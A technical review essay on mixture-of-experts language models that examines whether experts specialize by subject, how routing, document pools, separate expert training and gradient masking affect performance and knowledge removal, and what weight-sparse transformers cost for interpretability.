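Reduced interference is a plausible reason for the lower loss, since a common skill delayed a rare one in Liu and colleagues' shared networks. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that reducing interference would produce experts that each handle unrelated subjects. Medicine and football rarely come up in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little confusion. Anatomy and surgery often come up together, so an expert that handled both would have to keep them apart. This argument can explain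 why experts handle the subjects they do, but it doesn't establish how much of the lower loss comes from reduced interference. Li and colleagues suggest that the best active share is the one at which experts specialize most, but they did not test this either.

### Routing that ignores the subject

If the gain came from dividing inputs by subject, it should disappear when the router ignores subjects. Earlier studies of fixed routing have produced conflicting results. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that routers with random, untrained weights can match or beat learned ones, while *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) cites earlier work in which learned routing performed better.

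"Random" routing can mean several things. A router that picks a random expert for each token gives every expert the same mixture of tokens. A hash, which is a fixed but arbitrary rule, can send every occurrence of "bank" to the same expert, so the experts receive different words but not different subjects. A router with fixed random weights chooses experts based on the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts, so even an untrained router can divide tokens in a meaningful way.

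Ternovtsii and Bilak tried several such rules besides routing by position. Hashed routing, fixed random routing and routing to a single expert, tested in one run each, raised perplexity by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Their five main learned designs scored between 33.93 and 34.72 over 15 runs, and the differences among them were too small to matter. Hashed or fixed random routing would therefore score at least about 35, slightly worse than the dense model's 34.49. A standard router with 5.3 times as many routing parameters reached 32.76, but most of that advantage came from the extra parameters.

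Experts are probably more valuable than these models suggest. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained them on 1.64 billion tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words, so training made roughly 15 passes over the same text. Jha and colleagues' results suggest that this much repetition would substantially reduce a mixture-of-experts model's lead.

*Self-Routing* (2026) describes a router with no parameters of its own. It uses some of the numbers in a token's hidden state directly as scores for the experts. In small language models this worked about as well as a learned router, even when the designers chose the positions of those numbers at random before training, probably because the rest of the network can learn to put useful information in those positions. Routing tokens at random was substantially worse. A model can therefore do without a trained router, but its routing has to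 depend on the token's content.

The categories people use are not necessarily the best way to divide a task among experts. Nikolic and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. When each category had its own expert, the reconstruction error was 16.6. When the network learned its own routing among seven experts, the error fell to about 15.7. The two extra experts may account for some of this improvement, although learned routing also did better with most other numbers of experts. The learned groups resembled the categories but didn't match them exactly. This was a small image model, so it is weak evidence about language.

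Learned routers also make avoidable mistakes. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares the experts that trained routers chose with other sets that would have used the same amount of computation. In four language models, the routers chose well when the model was confident of the next token, but they missed better sets on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. In two of the models, retraining only the last layer's router changed results on competition mathematics. A better router could therefore improve a model's performance without changing its experts.

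### Removing experts from Command A+

A more direct test for division by subject is to remove the experts that seem to handle a subject and see what else the model gets worse at. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) did this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* with Command A+, an open model from Cohere that has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert and 128 others, eight of which run for each token.

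Salomone and colleagues recorded which experts the router used for different kinds of text. For each of six categories (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they picked the 16 experts that the router favored most strongly, excluding the shared expert. They registered these six families of experts and their expected roles before blocking any, so they could not redefine them to fit the results. Then they blocked one family at a time, which forced the router to use other experts.

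A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, removing it had to raise the loss on its own kind of text by more than the average effect of removing 16 random experts plus two standard deviations, calculated from about ten random sets. Second, the harm to any other language (for a language family) or skill (for a skill family) could be at most a third of the harm to its own. Salomone and colleagues applied these conditions first to the measured values and then, more strictly, to their 95% confidence intervals. Effects in the table are increases in loss, in nats.

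| Family | Effect on its own text | Random threshold | Largest effect elsewhere | Module by measured values | Module by strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, barely | No |
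| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | No | No |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict test. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, and raised the loss on other languages by at most 0.43. Salomone and colleagues point out that a router should find Arabic easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has its own script and its family failed. They accept that one passing module is not enough to tell what makes Arabic special.

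The other conclusions depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage. The Spanish family looked like a clean module on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed Arabic by an amount right at the permitted limit. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the two share machinery. The harm to general reasoning was much smaller when measured by the likelihood of the correct solution. Removing the code family did not change the number of programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics problems by 0.62.

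The accuracy tests were small. They used 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 MMLU-Pro questions, each run once, so a 16-point drop in mathematics is only four problems. The main results are firmer because they rest on the loss over 80 to 150 texts per category. Salomone and colleagues had run the model at reduced numerical precision, so they repeated the test at full precision. Arabic was again the only module under the strict rule, with an effect of 1.81, but Spanish now failed both rules.

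As a positive control, they applied the same procedure to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The overlap between two sets of experts is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3 it was 0.60 between languages and only 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+ the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so the groups were much less distinct. The procedure can detect separate groups in the routing, but these figures do not show that it would find modules by removing experts. They also ran no control with a model known to lack modules.

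Salomone and colleagues may have missed some modules because of how they defined the families. A family appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, since the Spanish and Arabic families share numbers 30 and 86. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so this definition would make it hard to detect a group of experts that handled code in only a few layers, with different numbers in each. Salomone and colleagues also studied only one model in depth and do not claim that one module in six is typical.

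### Whether single experts have readable jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in jobs narrower than whole subjects. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from the activity of a few units in each of 12 language models. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers that used a single unit often did almost as well as those that used many, while in dense models classifiers usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts.

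The comparison gives the mixture-of-experts models some advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer, which gave these models many more candidates than a dense model has. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Size alone does not explain the difference, since OLMoE, with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, clearly beat a related dense model with 7 billion.

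Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert's function in one sentence, based on the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the network's activity. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The functions were often very specific. One expert in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical suffixes.

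To check whether the experts influenced the output, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from the descriptions. For an expert that completes set phrases, one sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", where the expert should activate on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so choosing experts at random would leave a given expert out more often, 87.5% of the time.

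Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more skeptical. They note that a standard router calculates each expert's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. For example, if two hidden states are 0.1 apart and the router magnifies distances by at most a factor of three, their scores can be at most 0.3 apart. But in all five models they examined, some tokens with very different hidden states also got similar scores. They conclude that specialization comes from how the network arranges its hidden states, and that the router merely reflects this arrangement.

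They also found routing patterns that are hard to explain by subject. They took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. Solutions to the same problem written by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, and solutions to two different problems written by the same model shared at least as large a percentage. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used the same experts to process an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. It used different experts only once it began to write its answer to the question.

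Much of this is compatible with what Herbst and colleagues found. A hidden state carries information about the subject, the grammar and the likely next word, so routing that follows hidden states can also follow subjects. Wang and colleagues found that mathematical and general web texts tend to have different hidden states and use different experts. The 60% overlap is not evidence against a mathematics expert, because all the solutions would use that expert. The identical routing in late layers also seems to depend on the model, since it did not occur to the same degree in ERNIE-4.5, one of the models whose experts Herbst and colleagues described.

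Narrow jobs could even explain why most families in Command A+ failed. An expert that closes brackets is useful for mathematics and code, so removing it would harm both. Salomone and colleagues tested groups of experts against broad subjects, so their result doesn't show whether a single expert has a clear job.

The evidence conflicts on whether each expert specializes in one subject. Lasy and colleagues broke the activity of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They identified the 20 features that best predicted when each expert was used, and grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features fell into an average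 of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. A broad subject such as medicine could fill several clusters, but 11 is probably too many for an expert with a single narrow job.

Both studies used language models to describe the experts of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' descriptions scored 0.60 on average, while most of Herbst and colleagues' scored above 0.8. The scores probably differ because Herbst and colleagues described the passages in which an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues tried to predict all the cases in which the router would use it. An expert may have one prominent function and many minor ones, so a short description of the prominent one could be accurate but incomplete. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous skill by deleting an expert would need to know the minor functions too.

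A clear division of labor also doesn't always mean a better model. Wang and colleagues call specialization necessary for using parameters efficiently, because identical experts would waste storage. But Jha and colleagues found that specialization, measured by how much the loss rose when they removed a single expert, increased as models overfitted. In models with 128 experts, this rise was 2.3 times as large after 32 passes over the same text as after one pass, while performance on new text got worse. Routing settles early in training, so each expert sees a small and nearly fixed share of the text, and repetition lets it memorize that share. Dropout reduced both specialization and overfitting, although it hardly changed how early the routing settled.

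## Can experts be made to match subjects without losing performance?

Most experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model perform functions used in many subjects, so nobody can reliably delete the medical part of such a model or load only the mathematical part. If experts matched subjects, a hospital could contribute a medical expert without sharing its records, and a small computer could store only the experts it needs. Researchers have tried several ways of forcing parts of a network to match subjects, and most have compared the result with a similar model trained without that constraint.

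### Training experts on separate subjects

The most direct method is to train each expert on a different collection of text. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) started with three copies of Llama-2 7B, an open dense model from Meta, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Each copy improved in its own area but got worse at other tasks. The mathematics copy's score rose from 14.7% to 39.5% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

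They then combined the three copies and the original into a mixture-of-experts model. The four feed-forward networks in each layer became the experts, and the researchers averaged the other weights, including those for attention. The new router had to learn which two experts to use for each token, so they trained the whole model on a mix of all the text for another 80 billion tokens.

The joint models in the table never split up. They began as mixture-of-experts models with four identical copies of Llama-2's feed-forward networks.

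| Model | Tokens of new training | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | 533 billion | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| Joint, same text | 533 billion | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Joint, similar compute | 252 billion | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Dense, same text | 533 billion | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

The joint model trained on the same text was slightly better at mathematics and code and did worse mainly on knowledge. Forgetting may explain part of the knowledge gap, because that model trained on all the specialized text before the general mixture. The joint model that trained on the mixture throughout scored 41.3 on knowledge with half as much text. But the dense model also trained on the specialized text first and scored 39.6, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

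With similar compute, Branch-Train-MiX's lead shrinks to 0.6 points, too little to show that separate training produces a better model. The gain in training efficiency is clearer, as the method processed more than twice as much text in slightly less computing time (926 GPU-days against 1,007). This is possible because computers training separate copies don't have to exchange updates after every step.

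The final stage of joint training weakens the link between experts and subjects. In a shorter experiment without a load-balancing loss, the router hardly used the code expert and relied heavily on the mathematics expert. With the loss, the code expert became the busiest one for both code and mathematics. The loss raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 19.5% to 27.4%, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 34.6% to 29.8%, and the average was almost the same. Joint training also exposes every part of the model to all the text, so deleting the code expert might not remove all of the model's knowledge of code.

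Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, left out the joint stage so that organizations could contribute experts without showing anyone their text. Each owner of a private collection receives the same public model with 7 billion parameters, copies its feed-forward networks to make a new expert, and trains this expert alongside the originals while all the public model's weights stay frozen. Experts trained separately can then work together because each was trained to work with the same public model. A simplified version that didn't train the experts alongside the frozen originals scored 19.3 on mathematics, compared with 51.5 for the full method.

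The router also has to work without joint training. It has a separate list of weights for each expert, and each owner trains only the new expert's list against the public expert's frozen one, so the mathematics and code experts are never compared during training. To make up for this, Shi and colleagues subtract a constant from every private expert's score. Suppose a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.3 for mathematics and 1.6 for code, and the constant is 0.5. The adjusted scores are 0.8 for mathematics and 1.1 for code, so only the code expert scores higher than the public one. The owners can also pick out public text that resembles their own, which allows a little extra router training. This raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

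In their main test, Shi and colleagues combined the public model with experts on mathematics, code and educational text. They compared the combined model with joint models that had access to all the data.

| Tasks | Public model | FlexOlmo | Joint, same compute, half the text | Joint, same text, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.1 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Code | 1.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
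| Reasoning (BBH) | 35.6 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 54.4 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| Average of all tasks | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo gained 10.9 points over the public model, and joint training on the same text gained 14.6, so separate training achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from joint training. Shi and colleagues describe this 3.7-point difference as slight. Some of it may come from compute, because the joint model needed twice as much to get through the same text. The loss in performance was largest on code, where the combined model did worse than even its own code expert, which scored 22.4 alone.

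In return, an expert can be removed completely. No other part of the model has trained on its owner's text, so deleting the expert deletes everything the model learned from that text. In a larger version with seven private collections, removing the news expert lowered scores on news writing and had little effect on other tasks. Owners do not have to share their text, but some of it can still be extracted from the trained model. Given the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, a model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not trained on them.

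FlexOlmo also takes a lot of computation to run, because each expert is as large as the feed-forward networks of the whole public model. The larger version runs four of its eight experts on each token, using 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters. A three-expert version scored 52.8, against 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model trained with equal compute. However, the three-expert version needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce each token.

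### Letting documents define the groups

EMO, the model Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, needs no subject labels. Instead, it relies on documents usually staying on one subject. The router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Documents with similar content should then come to share experts.

To choose the pool, the router calculates its usual probabilities for every token, averages them over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. Suppose there are four experts and a document has two tokens, with these probabilities:

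| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Token B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A pool contains experts 1 and 3. The router gives expert 2 the highest probability for token B, but expert 2 is outside the pool. The router therefore rescales the token's probabilities to 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.6 for expert 3, and the token goes to expert 3 if only one expert runs.

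The load-balancing loss at first conflicted with restricting each document to a pool of experts, because designers usually calculate the loss on the few documents that one processor handles at a time. Suppose a processor has one document with a pool of 32 out of 128 experts. Even if the document uses all 32 equally, the loss is 4, compared with 1 for equal use of all 128, so the loss pushes the document's tokens toward experts outside the pool. This conflict made training unstable, with sudden jumps in gradient size.

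Wang and colleagues balanced over the documents on all processors at once, which removes the conflict. If four documents each use a separate pool of 32 experts, their combined use is even and the balancing loss is 1. Balancing then only encourages different documents to use different experts, so each document can stay in its own pool.

The model also adapted to the size of the pool used in training. In a trial with 130 billion training tokens and a fixed pool of 32 experts, it scored 36.6 on MMLU when it could use 32 experts but only 33.6 when it could use all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts to all of them. The scores rose to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all.

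The final model stores 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it and a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same design on a trillion tokens, then trained each on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. The table compares the full models, with no experts removed.

| Test suite | Standard model | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
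| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that EMO matches the standard model. This is fair if it means that the loss is small, but EMO scores lower on four of the five suites and about one point lower on average. Chance could explain some of the differences. GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems, so a difference of 1.9 points is about 25 problems. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on written answers, because those five tests have nearly 40,000 questions and the gap was also 1.8 points when both models had trained on 130 billion tokens. At that stage, the standard model beat a dense model with equal active parameters by 9.5 points on the same tests and EMO beat it by 7.7, so the pools lost about a fifth of the benefit of having experts on this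 suite. The other differences also had the same signs at 130 billion tokens, which suggests that the loss is real but small.

EMO's advantage over the standard model appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues kept the experts that the router used most on a few examples and discarded the rest. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 and the standard model about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model barely above chance.

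A selection method that takes more computation helped the standard model when many experts remained, but its scores still fell steeply as the number shrank. For EMO, the choice of method made little difference, and one test question preceded by a few solved examples was enough to find a good set of experts. In the versions trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's best 32 experts did as well as or better than a 32-expert model trained from scratch.

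An exception was MMLU's "other" category, for questions that fit nowhere else, where EMO's small subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject. The failure supports their explanation, since a subset that holds one subject should do badly on a mixture. It also means that only someone who knows in advance what the model will be used for can get the savings.

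EMO's expert groups seem to correspond to subjects. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts each token used, EMO's clusters matched topics such as health, American politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's matched kinds of words, such as prepositions and proper names.

Some of this structure can appear late in training. Wang and colleagues trained the standard model for a trillion tokens without document pools, then used pools for the last 50 billion. On MMLU, this model scored 42.3 with all its experts and 38.8 with a quarter of them. EMO, which used pools from the start, scored 42.8 and 41.4.

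A subject expert would be more useful if people could improve it separately and then return it to the full model. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues retrained a subset of 32 experts and put it back. The full model improved but did not do as well as the retrained subset alone. A plausible reason is that tokens in the full model could still go to the other 96 experts, which had not been retrained.

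These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the other experts lack knowledge of it, which matters for deleting dangerous knowledge. A standard model can be highly redundant. When Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts in Command A+ that were most shared across different kinds of text, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off EMO's experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, but they did not test whether this would remove the model's ability to produce such content.

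### Modules based on brain systems

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) modeled four modules on the brain networks for language, for demanding logical problems, for reasoning about other people's minds, and for memory and knowledge of the world. They started with small trained language models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention step. A router sends each token to one copy, so the number of active parameters stays close to the original, while the layers take up about four times as much storage.

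AlKhamissi and colleagues trained their model in three stages. They first trained the modules on 3,055 worked examples, in which a language model had labeled each sentence with the module that should process it. They then froze the modules and trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The modules largely kept their roles through this last stage, although it used about 300 times as many examples as the labeled set.

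The modules also affected the answers as expected. Removing the logic module greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics, whereas removing the social module slightly improved it. Removing the language module hurt performance on every benchmark.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with a dense model and with a network that had the same four copies but no assigned roles, both trained on the same data. Assigning roles caused no general loss in performance. Starting from a 1-billion-parameter model, the specialized version was significantly better, while at 3 billion parameters it differed significantly on only some benchmarks. They also report higher scores after removing the least useful module, but on some tests they chose the removal that scored best, so those scores are biased upward.

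The results don't establish that the brain is a good guide to dividing a language model. The experiments didn't test four sensible categories from another source, such as school subjects, and AlKhamissi and colleagues expect the method to work with other divisions. The match with the brain was also incomplete. When the researchers applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks, the language test identified the language module in early layers but the world-knowledge module in later ones. The social reasoning test was less successful at finding the social module, though it used only 10 pairs of examples.

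### Sending one subject to chosen parameters

Designers can isolate a single subject without a router or separate experts. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) controlled which parameters learn from which examples. The network calculates its outputs as usual, but during backpropagation a mask blocks the gradient from reaching parameters that should not learn from the current example.

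In a small demonstration, a network learned to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate network given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

Masks can also collect unlabeled material. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single position in its hidden state. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became linked to the same position, although the masks did not apply to them. This effect, which they call absorption, is important for removing dangerous knowledge because labels for such text are never complete.

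Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. An article labeled as biology passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved parameters off so the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles update all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

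They compared this with leaving articles out of the training data and expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The penalty should therefore be high on biology and low elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
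| Leave out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because models that skip some articles devote more of their training to the rest. The penalty for masking is only 5% on general knowledge (6% in the paper's introduction), but much larger on subjects closely related to biology. Part of that larger penalty is unavoidable because medicine and chemistry articles contain biology, so thoroughly removing biology also removes some medical and chemical knowledge.

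The knowledge seems to be gone, not just hidden. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology and measured how much text it took to restore ordinary performance. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, as many as the model trained without biology or its neighboring subjects. A model whose knowledge of biology was suppressed by a standard method after training needed only 13 million.

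Absorption also worked in a test with English and Spanish stories, where the masks missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model's loss on Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. Less leaked through in larger models, but the largest one compared had 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss, not what the models could do, and did not test mixture-of-experts models.

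### Whether the source of the division explains the cost

Wang and colleagues argue that subjects chosen by people restrict what a model can learn, and they propose document boundaries as a better basis for the division. The results support this only weakly, because EMO's experiments had no version with human labels, and nobody has trained the same model several times while changing only the basis for the division.

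There is better evidence that the method of separation affects how much performance declines. Shilov and colleagues also tried the original form of gradient routing on Wikipedia, with the same biology labels and the same number of reserved units. The resulting model finished training with about the same losses as the model without biology articles had reached after only 20% of its training. Their explanation is that blocking a gradient partway through the network also distorts the updates to parameters behind the block, whereas their own method calculates the full gradient first and then discards the unwanted updates.

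The performance loss also seems to depend on how strictly the experts are kept separate. Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo both use subjects chosen by people. Branch-Train-MiX trains its experts together at the end and shows no clear loss, while FlexOlmo never trains them together and scores 3.7 points below joint training. EMO trains its experts together throughout, and its constraint is fairly loose because pool sizes are drawn evenly between 8 and 127, which lets the average document use more than half of the experts. The brain-based modules have strict roles only during their short early training. These results come from different models and tests, so they can't show exactly how much strict separation hurts performance.

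How the experts were divided probably matters more for what people can do with them. FlexOlmo's data owners know exactly which text each expert learned from, so they can withdraw that text with a guarantee that it no longer affects the model. EMO's users have to find a subject's experts by testing, and they can't be sure the subject isn't also stored elsewhere in the model.

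## What does it cost to make a network readable?

A user can learn from EMO's document pools which experts handle medicine, but the computation inside each expert is still as hard to follow as in any other network. Some designers impose structure so that people can follow the computation itself.

There is a good reason to expect this to cost something. Ordinary networks seem to represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units. Researchers call this superposition. Two patterns interfere little if they are nearly at right angles, and the number of such patterns that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its size. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a classical theorem to estimate how much room a layer loses when a designer divides it. By that theorem, n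 units have room for about

e^(ε²·n/8)

patterns, where ε is the amount of interference the network can tolerate. With 1,024 units and ε = 0.5, this is e³², or about 79 trillion. If the designer splits the layer into four groups of 256 units and every feature has to stay within one group, there is room for only 4 × e⁸, or about 12,000. Nobody knows how many features a real layer needs, so the loss may not matter in practice. But superposition lets a network pack in more features for the same reason that it makes the network hard to read.

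### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and set the rest to zero. If a table contains 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 and the limit is two weights, the last two become zero. A zeroed weight still receives a gradient and can return, but only if a single step makes its absolute value larger than that of a surviving weight, which is 0.5 in this example.

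Early choices are therefore hard to reverse. That may be why training worked much better when it started with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit on nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. Pruned dense networks likewise beat networks that are sparse from the start. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A mixture-of-experts layer also leaves most of its parameters idle for any given token, but almost none of its weights are zero.

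To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can still perform the task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single units or attention channels, and edges, the nonzero weights between them. They considered a circuit with fewer edges more readable.

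They find a circuit much as Csordás and colleagues found masks, but they put the trainable switches on nodes instead of weights. Switching a node off freezes its activity at its average over the training text, and training keeps both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful slope for training, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

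At any given task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some circuits are small enough to describe completely. For example, the circuit that closes quoted strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

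Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence that we understand the circuit than a small edge count is.

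The examples probably make the method look better than it is, since Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. Freezing nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activity with values from other inputs, and the circuits did much worse on it in early experiments. Drori raised a related concern in a 2026 post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

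### Why equal loss is not equal cost

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but increases the model's loss. Designers can choose any point along this trade-off. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, so circuits can be smaller at the same loss.

If a layer connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others through 10,000 nonzero weights, each unit has 10. Doubling the units on both sides quadruples the number of possible connections. If the number of nonzero weights stays at 10,000, each unit has only five, which makes it easier to read, and the network has more ways to place the weights, which lets it fit the data better. Gao and colleagues found that widening networks this way reduced both loss and circuit size. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but generally made the circuits larger.

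A larger model also takes more computation, which a comparison at equal loss doesn't account for. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size therefore comes from comparing a sparse model with a dense one that uses far less compute.

Readable networks are computationally inefficient, mostly because of hardware. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a program that doesn't skip the zeros does 1,000 multiplications for each one that matters. Skipping the zeros helps only partly, because an Nvidia H100 processor does about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered weights don't form solid blocks. Training takes even more computation because the method also calculates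 gradients for the zeroed weights and starts from a dense network.

Better programs could recover some of this. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse weights would fall short of dense hardware, because it would need extra space for the wiring to route each weight. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

Readability has also been hard to scale. Gao and colleagues could not preserve it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, still lists this as an obstacle. More complex tasks also produce circuits in which one node does several jobs.

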